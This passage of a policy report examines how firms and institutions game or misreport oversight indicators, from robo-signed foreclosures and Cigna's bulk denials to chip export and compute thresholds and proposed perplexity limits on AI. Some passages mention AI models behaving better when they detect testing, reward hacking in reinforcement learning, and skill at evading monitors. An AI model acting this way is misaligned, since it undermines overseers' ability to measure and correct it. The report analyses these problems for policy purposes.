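When there is little outside checking, the easiest way to look good is to report a false number. Independent measurement at predictable times makes lying riskier, so people instead change what they do while they are being measured. A regulator that replaces self-reports with scheduled inspections may therefore get accurate figures that don't represent usual conditions. The Gujarat engineers avoided both problems by measuring the pollution themselves on unannounced visits.

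The experiment shows that auditors whom factories choose and pay can be very unreliable, even when the law threatens to ban them for false reports. The new auditors also faced surprise checks, so the experiment does not show that independent pay is enough on its own. In China, by contrast, automation alone produced a large and immediate change. Local governments had as much to lose from high readings as before, but they could no longer edit the readings before anyone else saw them.

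Automation worked so well partly because a machine can count particles. A machine can also count a nurse's paid hours, but it can't measure how carefully she examines a resident, and transmitting those hours automatically would not stop a nursing home from adding staff who have little to do.

None of these studies shows how common misreporting is in general, because researchers tend to look where they already suspect it and where a second measurement exists. In Gujarat, for example, regulators, auditors and factories had all told the researchers before the experiment that the audits were unreliable.

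## Human review where rules already require it

A signature on a decision shows that somebody approved it but not whether they checked it, a weakness it shares with a nursing home's payroll records. Courts, insurance regulators and city governments already attach consequences to human review, sometimes with a lot of money at stake.

### Foreclosure affidavits

In 23 American states and other jurisdictions, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. Judges there routinely decide these cases without a trial, relying on an affidavit in which an employee of the mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments, swears that they know the facts of the debt. Foreclosures surged after 2007, and some servicers handled more than 25,000 a month. Many of their employees signed affidavits without checking them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

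The leader of one team at the servicer Ally testified that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month, according to *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (HUD Office of Inspector General, 2012), a report by the US housing department's watchdog. At 400 a day, he would have had 72 seconds per affidavit if he did nothing else for eight hours. At Wells Fargo, some employees signed up to 600 documents a day. Notaries, who were supposed to watch them sign, stamped up to 1,000 a day, and a few stamped documents that nobody had signed yet. *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (HUD Office of Inspector General, 2012) adds that the bank gave signers the title "vice president of loan documentation" only so that they could sign. One of them had previously worked in a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

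Signers told upper management they could not handle the work. In March 2008 management responded by cutting the time allowed for processing affidavits from between five and seven days to one or two. An email encouraged signers to set aside 30 minutes a day for the job. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in a morning, so anyone who kept to the half-hour had less than 18 seconds for each.

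One middle manager planned to have her staff read and verify every affidavit for two weeks to find out how many people the work required. Within days, upper management noticed the backlog and told her to return to the old practice. Signers skipped the reading because their workload left no time for it. The managers who ended the trial had seen what real review would require and chose not to provide it. The result was misreporting, as this report uses the term, because employees swore to knowledge they did not have.

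The evidence that this happened is strong. The inspectors interviewed 22 signers at Wells Fargo and looked at affidavits for 21 loans, and nobody had properly checked any of the affidavits. The sample was not statistical. The bank's managers and lawyers also sat in on some interviews, but their presence seems more likely to have led signers to hide bad practice than to invent it. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators found the same practice across the industry when they examined 14 servicers in late 2010. They also found too few staff and too much emphasis on speed.

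It is much less clear how many borrowers were harmed. The regulators read about 2,800 files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that servicers generally had the documents to prove their right to foreclose. Where an affidavit and the servicer's records disagreed about the debt, the difference was typically less than $500 and went against the borrower a little under half the time. But some foreclosures should have stopped, for example because the borrower was in the military, had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. A careful reader might have caught these. Someone who signs everything unread will still be right in most cases, so the missing review is hard to notice from the results.

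Inspectors looked at 36 JPMorgan Chase foreclosures and found documentation of the amount owed in only four, three of which had the wrong amount, according to American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers*.

The regulators admitted that their sample was too small to estimate how many foreclosures were wrongful, and ordered the servicers to hire independent firms to look for borrowers who had lost money. Those reviews also ran into problems, and in January 2013 regulators settled with 10 of the 14 servicers for $8.5 billion instead of waiting for the results, as Inside Mortgage Finance reported in *Federal Regulators Settle Robosigning Foreclosure Issues with 10 Bank Servicers* (2013).

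A separate $25 billion settlement in 2012 required five large servicers to make sure that signers had personally reviewed reliable evidence. Wells Fargo had already begun training its signers in October 2010. The HUD Office of Inspector General was still worried, because the signers were now checking some figures against a screen of compiled data instead of the underlying records. That check would miss any error already in the compiled data.

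### Cigna's bulk denials

In many American states, one of a health insurer's own doctors must review a claim before the insurer can refuse to pay on medical grounds. A nurse usually screens the claim first, and the whole process can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used to find it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to review the claims.

That changed with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the ordered test necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, called a medical director, to approve the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that medical directors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or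 about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full-time for those two months.

The reporters relied on internal company documents and interviews with former employees, some anonymous. One former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Every month the directors received a scorecard that tracked how many PxDx cases they had cleared. According to one scorecard, a single director denied 121,000 claims in two months.

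Cigna's planning figures show why the speed mattered. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If each refusal had required a conventional review costing a few hundred dollars, the company would have lost money by refusing. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so it could expect few denials to get a proper review later.

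Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that the denials are less than 1% of all claims Cigna receives. It also said that directors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the plans. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the software would have checked about five million claims.

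Cigna, however, calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by policyholders in California. It maintains that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The lawsuit is partly about what counts as a doctor's decision. Some of Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected that reading, finding that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director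 pushes the button".

The ruling concerns wording and does not settle the facts, because at that stage a judge assumes that most of what the plaintiffs allege is true. The judge also dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified any plan terms entitling them to the money. He dropped three plaintiffs from the rest of the case after Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had never processed their claims. In August 2026 the two sides had nearly finished exchanging documents and proposed a schedule that gave them until March 2027 to argue whether the case could proceed as a class action, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

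The doctors' quick sign-off on rejections at Cigna was part of the system's design, not a result of overload. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that requiring doctors to review each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors.

Whether it was also gaming depends on what the doctor's signature is for. If the doctor only has to confirm that two codes don't match, one second may be enough, and a computer could do it alone. If the law requires a doctor to consider whether the patient is an exception, nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds. One patient in the ProPublica story, himself a physician, appealed twice over a $350 vitamin D test. After seven months, an outside doctor who read his records found the test justified, and Cigna paid. His case shows that reading a patient's records can change the decision,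 but not how often it would.

### New York's hiring law

In New York City, an employer's description of its own hiring process can determine whether the city's bias-audit law applies to it. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to have it independently audited each year for race and gender bias, publish the results, and tell applicants that they use it. The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

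Suppose two companies buy the same hiring software. One weights the software's score at 40% and the interview and the applicant's experience at 30% each. The other weights all three equally. Only the first company needs an audit, although the two may well hire the same people. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge them.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested how this worked in practice about five months after the law took effect. In the study, 155 students looked for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The study could not establish how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use the software, might have decided that its software falls outside the law, might still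 be waiting for an auditor, or might have done the audit without publishing it. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an observer can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers have a reason not to publish an audit. The fine for breaking the law is at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit might provide the evidence for one. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The ratio is the rate at which the software selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. American practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The software may be fair, but the same pattern would appear if employers with low ratios had not published their audits, even if every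 audit was honest.

Officials have done little to settle the matter. The law relies on complaints from applicants, who can rarely tell whether it covers the software they encounter. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, as DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked 32 companies and found one not complying. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

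There is good evidence that New York doesn't know which employers are complying, but hardly any that employers changed the weights, or their descriptions of them, to escape the law. Employers could also be silent because they are confused by the new rule or don't know about it.

### European courts on token involvement

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions made by a machine alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can escape the restriction by adding a human reviewer, and a reviewer who approves everything costs the least.

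Two courts have considered how decisions are made in practice, not just the formal arrangement. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had observed that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The test therefore depends on how lenders behave, which can be checked by comparing scores with outcomes. New York's test depends much more on how the employer describes its process.

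The other case concerned Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that specialists in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that the human review was much more than a symbolic act, partly because the company had not explained the reviewers' qualifications or knowledge. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also treated drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles as automated decisions.

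Uber lost because it could not show that real review took place, which does not prove that none did. The rulings concern only a few drivers and one borrower, so they do not show how common token reviewers are. But they give companies a reason to keep evidence of what their reviewers know and do.

### Takeovers from self-driving cars

California has counted human interventions for longer than most regulators. It has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how often the car gave up control because of a failure or the safety driver took over for safety reasons. The state calls these events disengagements. It has never set a pass mark, but journalists and investors have used the miles driven per disengagement to rank companies, which gave the companies a commercial reason to keep disengagements low.

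Each company decides which takeovers count. In its first report, covering the 14 months to November 2015, Google listed 341 disengagements. It also said that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons that it did not have to report. Leaving those out may be fair, since a driver who takes over to park has not prevented a crash. But a small change in how a company sorts thousands of events could easily double or halve a total of 341.

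A company can also get a better figure without improving the car by testing on quiet streets. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported 18,050 miles per disengagement, up from about 206 the year before, and overtook Waymo, the successor to Google's project. Baidu's figure came from six disengagements in 108,300 miles, while Waymo had driven more than 1.4 million miles. Baidu's cars may have improved, its routes may have been easier, or it may have counted disengagements differently, and readers can't tell which from the published totals.

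Waymo said in 2020 that the count gave no useful insight into its cars, and its rival Cruise made a similar complaint. Both had an interest in playing down a ranking they had just lost, but the criticism is sound. A count like this also gives companies a reason to discourage drivers from taking over when in doubt, which regulators should want drivers to do. There is no good evidence that companies did discourage them. The count also covered only testing, so it missed commercial robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the annual count with more specific reports of system failures.

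### What reviewers miss without any incentive to miss it

In all these cases somebody gained from quick or rare intervention. Experiments can remove that motive, and reviewers still let many errors through.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to assess its answers critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Despite their training, these doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The sample is small.

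Bias seems even harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because no single decision looks wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job applicants with the help of a simulated AI system. People chose white and non-white applicants about equally often when the system made no recommendation or showed no racial preference, but they followed it up to 90% of the time when it strongly favoured one group. These participants were not recruiters, but experience may not help much. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

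Reviewers can become more likely to accept a system's mistakes when correcting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Many organisations ask reviewers to write a justification whenever they disagree with the software, which has the same drawback because it makes agreeing less work.

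In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

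Every radiologist looked at every image, so a regulator counting reviews would have recorded a 100% review rate. Yet even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images that came with an incorrect suggestion.

None of these experiments reproduces a real workplace. The researchers planted far more errors than a good system makes, and no patient or applicant suffered from a mistake. Higher stakes might make people more careful. But someone who has seen a system be right 500 times in a row may pay less attention to the next case than a volunteer does in an hour-long experiment.

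Better AI doesn't necessarily make human review more useful either. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. One cause is that reviewers also change correct answers. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and a reviewer corrects 30 of them but wrongly overturns 198 (2%) of the 9,900 correct decisions. The 2.3% override rate might suggest that the reviewer is exercising independent judgment, but the number of errors has risen from 100 to 268.

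Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Drawing on earlier research of this kind, Green found that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes officials more willing to use a flawed algorithm and shifts blame for its failures from those who chose it to the person at the end of the process. He proposed that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. The middle manager at Wells Fargo was running a small test of that sort when her superiors stopped her.

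### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and access to public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

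These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of decisions that people review, the time they spend or the rate at which they disagree. Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself, since the doctors in Pakistan had trained for 20 hours and still followed bad advice. The article comes closest to a numerical minimum for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it. Foreclosure affidavits also needed two people, a signer and a notary, and at Wells Fargo both routinely skipped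 their part.

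## AI and chip companies facing numerical limits

Regulators apply numerical limits to some parts of the AI industry, though the EU's AI Act sets none for human oversight. The US government restricts exports of chips above certain speeds, and the EU and some US states place extra legal obligations on companies that use more than a set amount of computation to train a model.

### Chips designed to the export limits

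In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once:

- a processing score of 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
- a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips

The second limit mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

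Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it did the same with its newer H100. The Chinese version, the H800, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, but still scored about 15,800 for processing, more than three times the limit.

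This was all legal, and Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's test. The slower connection did handicap buyers, though they could work around some of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software that moved most of the data while the chips were calculating.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange. It kept the processing limit of 4,800 and added lower limits that depend on *performance density*, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could get the same computing power from more, smaller chips. Within weeks, the press reported the specifications of three new Nvidia chips for China, and a gaming card followed in December.

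| Chip | Limit it had to stay below | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Score of 2,400 (at its density) | 2,368 |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 (at its score) | 3.14 |
| L2 | Score of 1,600 | 1,544 |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | Score of 4,800 | About 4,710 |

This is bunching in product designs, and it is visible without statistics. Whether it is gaming depends on what the limits were for. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing speed, so it was much worse for training large models, as the government intended. But it read its memory faster than the H100 did, and memory speed often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. The government agreed to allow sales again that summer.

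Each version of the rule restricted what the government then thought mattered most, and Nvidia kept its chips as useful as it could in other respects. This was to be expected, since the government published exact limits partly so that exporters would know what they could sell.

### Computation used in training

Developers count training computation in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 16 trillion tokens therefore takes about $6\times10^{11}\times1.6\times10^{13}=9.6\times10^{24}$ operations.

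That is just under the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$.

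A company can make a model more capable without adding much to this count. One method is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek further trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples generated by its much larger R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, against 47% when DeepSeek trained the same model by trial and error. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, this training took about $1.5\times10^{21}$ operations, or 0.04% of what the original training had needed. Generating the examples would add roughly another 0.01%, plus the operations used for drafts that DeepSeek threw away.

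Another method is to let a finished model compute for longer on each question, for example by reasoning at length or making several attempts. A count of training computation does not include this extra computation. A third possibility is for one company to build a model and another to improve it, so that neither does all the training.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 close some of these gaps. A developer has to count the computation used for initial training, its own later training and generating synthetic data, and should estimate the total before the main training run starts. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. If the original model took $3\times10^{25}$ operations, another company could use $9\times10^{24}$ to improve it without taking on these duties, though that is almost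 enough to trigger the presumption of systemic risk for a new model.

Counting synthetic data does little about distillation either, as the DeepSeek example shows, because most of the computation went into training the stronger model. New York's legislature addressed distillation more directly in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered distilled copies of the largest models if their computation cost more than $5 million. The governor then negotiated amendments to bring the act closer to California's law. More generally, the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the $10^{25}$ threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

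Nobody has shown that any company kept a model below one of these thresholds on purpose, though many capable models fall below the American one. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes training after the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

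Anthropic says algorithms have become so efficient that total computation no longer tracks ability well. This is more plausible than deliberate avoidance, since efficiency saves money whether or not a law exists. Anthropic had also been asking since June to lower the threshold to $10^{25}$, which would be a strange request from a company trying to stay below $10^{26}$. The word "most" also means that some models may be above the threshold. One such model is enough to make a company a "frontier developer" under California's law, though some of the law's duties apply only to the models that cross the threshold.

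Researchers would struggle to detect avoidance if it did exist. The usual test is to look for bunching, but companies rarely publish their training computation, and outsiders' estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of three, are too rough to distinguish a model at 95% of the threshold from one at 130%. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing $3\times10^{26}$ for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. After the disclosure, he thought several of them had probably used less than $10^{26}$.

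### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If computation no longer tracks ability, a rule could use a number that measures ability more directly. A language model first learns by *pretraining*, in which it predicts the next token in a huge amount of text. Its *loss* is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its *perplexity* is $e$ to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model had given each correct token a probability of about one half.

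In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code and argued that developers should use this measure for comparisons and shared safety standards. He proposed common limits, based on "perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. He expected new and possibly transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best released model was at 0.761 and an unreleased one at 0.732.

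Eight days later, on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

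Perplexity has advantages as a basis for numerical limits. It measures broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam that models learn to pass. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training, which gives some warning. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

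Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is 1.2 per token. The second splits it into two, so its loss is 0.6 per token. A company approaching a limit could therefore move away from it by using longer tokens, which would raise its loss per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would prevent this form of gaming.

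### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses and called the measure "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI published with Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports the figures.

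| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz likewise observed that loss hardly differed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

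Kaplan's second point was that a company can easily make its pretraining loss look worse. It could change how it adjusts the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. The model might still be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a high one does the company almost no harm. But to lower its capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about a good one, and an auditor could more easily catch the lie. In the earlier models, this means the cost of gaming is close to zero for loss and high for the capability index.

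*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. If a very capable model never writes the letter Z and so gives it a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, because $-\ln 0$ is infinite. Anybody would notice that, but smaller distortions are enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68, inside the range that worried Pachocki, and its developer makes it give one in every hundred correct tokens only 1/150 of the usual probability. The loss rises by $\ln(150)/100$, or 0.05, to 0.73, which is about the same as the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model.

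Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly retrain a model to reveal abilities the company had disguised. Even then, it might be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company can have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to divide text differently.

The last drawback is that if a rule limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for it, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase high scores by unwanted means. As evidence, he cited an automated audit of four Claude models that had gone through the later training together. Misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, so better pretraining seemed to help.

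The evidence comes from only four models, and Kaplan called it preliminary. The largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may simply have behaved better for the test. OpenAI, by contrast, reasonably worries that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing down their reasoning. Kaplan accepted this but expected the monitoring models to improve as well.

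Companies facing a limit on perplexity could shift their effort from pretraining to other training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among downloadable models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. But that estimate comes from a period without a limit. As the Lucas critique would suggest, companies barred from better pretraining would probably work harder on everything else, so the limit would slow them less.

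Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, so a company could catch up very quickly if it later broke the limit or the limit ended. They still favour the proposal because they think it would gain time and set a standard that others could improve, and that people would probably notice the worst gaming.

The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki had himself said it was a problem that perplexity does not capture later training, and had asked for other measurements alongside it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's capability, its skill at evading monitors and how far AI speeds up AI research. 机器之心 also lists the share of the work that keeps a human in the loop.

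Kaplan's argument about cost also applies to that share, since customers don't pay for it any more than they pay for a high or low pretraining loss. An AI company could inflate it with two-second approvals of research that AI agents have already finished. This would be harder to detect than a slow chip, because anyone who has the chip can measure its speed.

But this is so far only an argument. There is no agreed limit on perplexity for a company to game, and no proof that anyone has avoided a computation threshold. Nvidia's chips are the only clear case here of a company designing a product to meet a numerical limit. They show how quickly and exactly a company can do this when it knows the limit and a large market depends on it. But Nvidia changed a product and reported its specifications accurately, so its case is little evidence of how honestly a company would report on its own reviewers'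 work.

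## How firms would manage human-oversight indicators

Any prediction of how firms would respond to a threshold on human oversight has to rest on how they responded to other thresholds and on what each gaming tactic would cost them. The prediction deserves high confidence if several industries have already used the same tactic, moderate confidence if there is one close precedent, and low confidence if it rests on costs alone.

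Firms already have a reason to make their AI systems look well supervised, and a threshold would add another by penalizing those that fall short. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that writers use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems look as good as possible, much as polluting companies use green slogans. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but cannot in practice judge independently, for example because they lack time, expertise or authority.

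### What researchers propose to measure

The most formal proposal comes from RAND, an American research institute. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. In that theory, a coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

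Suppose five people at a bank decide on large loans by majority vote. Any three of them can decide a loan, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three people each. The bank then gives two of the seats to AI systems. Of the ten minimal coalitions, only one now consists entirely of people, six contain two people and one AI system, and three contain one person and both systems. The coalitions are as large as before, but their composition shows that people have lost influence. If the bank later lets one of the systems decide alone on loans under €50,000, the minimal coalition for those loans shrinks to that system alone.

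People at this bank lose influence because AI systems take their seats and gain votes. Moon and Boudreaux also describe *agenda control*, in which AI systems choose the options that people vote on. They recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggested simpler figures, such as how often people override an AI system, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is. RAND is also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

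*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of automation inside AI companies, including the time researchers spend reviewing AI output. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, suggests tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers indicators of this kind.

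Many of these figures measure how much people use AI, not how much control they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a world in which everyone uses AI to write their code. The share of AI-written code would be the same whether programmers had more control than ever over what they build or approved whatever the AI wrote. A threshold on AI use would therefore penalise some firms whose staff are in control. It would also give every firm a reason to understate how important its AI is. Chan and colleagues suspect that researchers could have a reputational incentive to understate AI's part in important decisions.

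Such descriptions are open to interpretation. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. AI leads a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. To stay under a limit on that figure, a company could reclassify some of its supervisors as collaborators with the AI. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and no limit yet gives it a reason to.

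### The share of decisions reviewed

A firm that has to review a minimum share of its decisions can meet that minimum by approving them faster or by changing what counts as one decision. Changing the definition takes little effort and keeps review times looking respectable.

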